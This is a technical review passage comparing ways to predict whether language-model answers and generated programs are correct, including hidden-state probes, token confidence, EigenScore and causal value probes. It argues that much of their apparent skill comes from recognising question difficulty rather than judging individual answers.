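Predictors of program correctness do transfer between benchmarks, as Campos and colleagues conclude, but training them added almost nothing over using confidence. After a change of benchmark, none of the trained predictors beat confidence by more than 0.006, and confidence requires no graded programs. Training helped more after a change of language, at least for Qwen, where LAT and the two causal methods stayed 0.044 to 0.054 ahead of confidence. For gpt-oss, no trained predictor was significantly better than confidence.

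EigenScore gives one score per problem, so Campos and colleagues tested whether it could predict which problems the model would solve at least half the time. For Qwen, its AUROC was 0.658 on BigCodeBench but only 0.504 on LiveCodeBench, where confidence averaged over the same programs reached 0.877. The pattern reversed for gpt-oss, which had an AUROC of 0.518 on BigCodeBench and 0.660 on LiveCodeBench. EigenScore was unreliable even though it has no fitted weights that could become outdated. It may also be a poor measure of agreement for code, since two working programs can be written very differently.

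### The problem or the program

After a change of language, every predictor was weak at distinguishing correct from incorrect programs for the same problem. AUROCs were between 0.58 and 0.64 within a problem, compared with 0.67 to 0.81 when pooled across problems. Even LAT was in the lower range, although its training compares working and failing programs for the same problem, which should remove difficulty as a cue.

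Campos and colleagues tested how much the probes depend on the problem by training one on the hidden state at the end of the problem, before the model had written any code, and another on the hidden state at the end of the finished program.

| Model | Probe reads | Same language, pooled | Same language, within | New language, pooled | New language, within |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Problem only | 0.891 | 0.514 | 0.755 | 0.531 |
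| Qwen | Problem and program | 0.895 | 0.620 | 0.795 | 0.627 |
| gpt-oss | Problem only | 0.720 | 0.524 | 0.669 | 0.478 |
| gpt-oss | Problem and program | 0.864 | 0.781 | 0.673 | 0.623 |

(A probe that reads only the problem should score exactly 0.5 within problems. The small departures are probably numerical noise, so differences of about 0.02 in those columns mean little.)

For Qwen in a familiar language, letting the probe read the program raised the pooled AUROC by just 0.004, to 0.895. The probe scored almost as well before the code was written, so the high score is weak evidence that it can check code.

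The gpt-oss probe learned to judge individual programs, but this ability mostly failed to transfer to a new language. Reading the program added 0.144 to the pooled score in a familiar language, where the within-problem AUROC was 0.781, but only 0.004 in a new one. The probe's ability to recognize hard problems declined much less. The Qwen probe ranked programs within a problem no worse in a new language, and its score dropped because it recognized hard problems less well.

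### Reading the numbers that control the verdict

The causal methods try to avoid misleading cues by using only the part of the hidden state that determines the model's verdict. Campos and colleagues find it as follows:

1. Take two programs that the model judged correctly.
2. Copy part of the hidden state from the second run into the first, and let the first run continue.
3. Adjust which part to copy, described by six directions, until the first run gives the second program's verdict.

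The value probe is a logistic regression on the six resulting numbers. Counterfactual simulation copies a program's six numbers into 16 other runs and measures how consistently those runs produce that program's verdict. The table gives pooled AUROCs for predicting whether the model's verdict is right.

| Predictor | Qwen, new language | Qwen, Live to Big | Qwen, Big to Live | gpt-oss, new language | gpt-oss, Live to Big | gpt-oss, Big to Live |
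|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.643 | 0.552 | 0.669 | 0.536 | 0.598 | 0.544 |
| Probe | 0.668 | 0.480 | 0.516 | 0.668 | 0.478 | 0.476 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.728 | 0.453 | 0.680 | 0.691 | 0.572 | 0.556 |
| Value probe | 0.728 | 0.485 | 0.695 | 0.646 | 0.599 | 0.605 |

The value probe's clearest success was on Qwen in a new language, where it beat the best non-causal predictor by an average of 0.042, with a 95% interval of about 0.021 to 0.063. Probes on six random directions scored 0.48 to 0.61, compared with 0.70 to 0.75 for the learned ones, so having only six inputs doesn't explain the advantage. The advantage came mainly from identifying problems on which Qwen's judgments are unreliable. Within problems, all of the predictors trained for Qwen scored about 0.62.

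The advantage didn't extend to gpt-oss or to predicting whether the program works, and none of the methods transferred reliably between benchmarks. In some gpt-oss layers, copying the six numbers changed the verdict as intended more than 90% of the time, but a value probe on them predicted whether the verdict was right no better than one on random directions.

### What hidden states add in a looped model

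Kirin examined what hidden states add to more easily obtained signals in Ouro-RLTT, a model that runs each token through its layers four times. In the main task, a set of synthetic logic questions, the model had to decide whether a statement was true, false or unknown given some facts and rules.

At the end of the reasoning, adding hidden states to answer length and token confidence raised AUROC from 0.652 to 0.763. However, the model had often stated its conclusion by then, so the probe might have been checking an answer instead of predicting one. Kirin therefore repeated the test on the first 48 tokens of reasoning, using only answers that hadn't reached a conclusion by that point. The fixed cutoff also removed length as a cue. Hidden states scored 0.758 and token confidence scored 0.515.

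Much of this gap disappeared once the baseline included question difficulty. On 1,164 new questions, hidden states improved on token confidence alone by 0.153. The gain shrank to the uncertain 0.053 mentioned earlier when the baseline also included six facts about each question, such as the length of its proof. This baseline is demanding because one of the six facts was the correct option, which a user wouldn't know.

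Question difficulty can't fully explain the probe's performance, because the probe could also separate right from wrong answers to the same question. It scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 test pairs, compared with 52% for token confidence combined with the question features. Kirin traced much of this to timing. In most pairs the wrong answer reached its conclusion first, and the probe scored the right answer higher in 76% of those pairs but only 52% of the others. The probe may be detecting when the model reaches a conclusion too early.

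The same information was available in the text. A simple classifier on the words of the question and the first 48 tokens was right in 75% of the 73 pairs. The result also hasn't been shown to hold elsewhere. The probe scored the right answer higher in 53% of pairs on GSM8K and 57% on another version of Ouro, and both intervals included 50%.

### Merging several measures of difficulty

In the opening example, suppose there are three noisy measures of whether a question is easy. Each averages 1 higher on easy questions than on hard ones, and its noise has a standard deviation of 1 and is unrelated to correctness. One signal alone has a pooled AUROC of 0.71. If the noise in the three is independent, averaging them raises this to 0.81, and adding more such signals could bring it close to 0.90. Within-question AUROC is 0.50 in every case.

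Merging the signals in this example only averages out the noise in their measurements of a single cue, question difficulty. The signals would look complementary, because their errors differ and merging them clearly beats the best one. However, wrong answers to easy questions still get high scores, and adding more measures of difficulty makes those scores more consistently high.

A test of a merged predictor can separate better judgement of answers from better estimates of difficulty in several ways:

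- Include a question-only baseline, such as a classifier on the question's text or a probe at the end of the prompt. If the merged score barely beats it, most of the score may be difficulty.
- Add the question-only score to the combiner's baseline and measure what the other signals still contribute.
- Grade several answers per question, and report within-question AUROC for the merged score and for each input.
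- Score each answer by how often the model's other answers to the question are right, as Bulut did, to see how high a pooled AUROC can get from difficulty alone. This score can't serve as a within-question baseline. Leaving out a right answer lowers the average of the rest, so the score always ranks right answers below wrong ones to the same question.

Comparing questions of similar difficulty is a weaker check, because problems at the same level can still differ in how hard they are for a particular model. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) found that models' hidden states represent difficulty for humans differently from difficulty for the model. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) compared problems within each of MATH's five difficulty levels. A probe beat the model's own judgement at every level for all three models tested, by 0.021 to 0.188, so its advantage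 isn't limited to easy problems.

Neither the code study nor the looped-model study combined all three signals. Campos and colleagues scored their predictors separately. Kirin came closer, adding the early probe to a baseline that included agreement among four finished answers, their length, token confidence and the question features, but not stated confidence. The probe made no measurable difference to decisions about which answers to accept. Among logic answers that every other usable sample agreed with, it still separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.69, but only 36 of those 1,855 answers were wrong, which left little room for improvement.

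### When recognizing hard questions is enough

A predictor that recognizes difficulty is useful for deciding which questions to send to a human. In the opening example, deferring every hard question raises accuracy on the questions the model answers from 50% to 90%. Campos and colleagues make the same distinction for code. Their predictors are better suited to choosing which problems need checking than to choosing among programs for one problem.

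Difficulty estimates can also help decide how much computation to use on a question. Lugoloobi and colleagues used probes on the question to choose among two 7-billion-parameter models and gpt-oss-20b at three levels of reasoning effort. On MATH, this matched the 92% accuracy of gpt-oss-20b at its highest effort and cost about 70% less. Zhou and colleagues used token certainty early in each response to decide how many more responses to sample. Compared with always sampling 256 responses, this generated 82% fewer tokens and lowered the accuracy of majority voting from 78.7% to 78.4%.

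This ability may sometimes transfer to a new task. Xi and colleagues trained a probe on TriviaQA answers from Qwen3 14B and tested it on MATH-500, a subset of MATH. Its AUROC was 0.864, compared with 0.638 for stated confidence on the same answers. The probe did far better than Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' trivia-trained probes did on GSM8K, perhaps because it read the hidden state after the model had finished reasoning. The result is pooled, so it doesn't show how much of the transfer came from recognizing hard problems. The probe's probabilities were also poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.398, so anyone deferring problems below a fixed probability would need to reset the cut-off.
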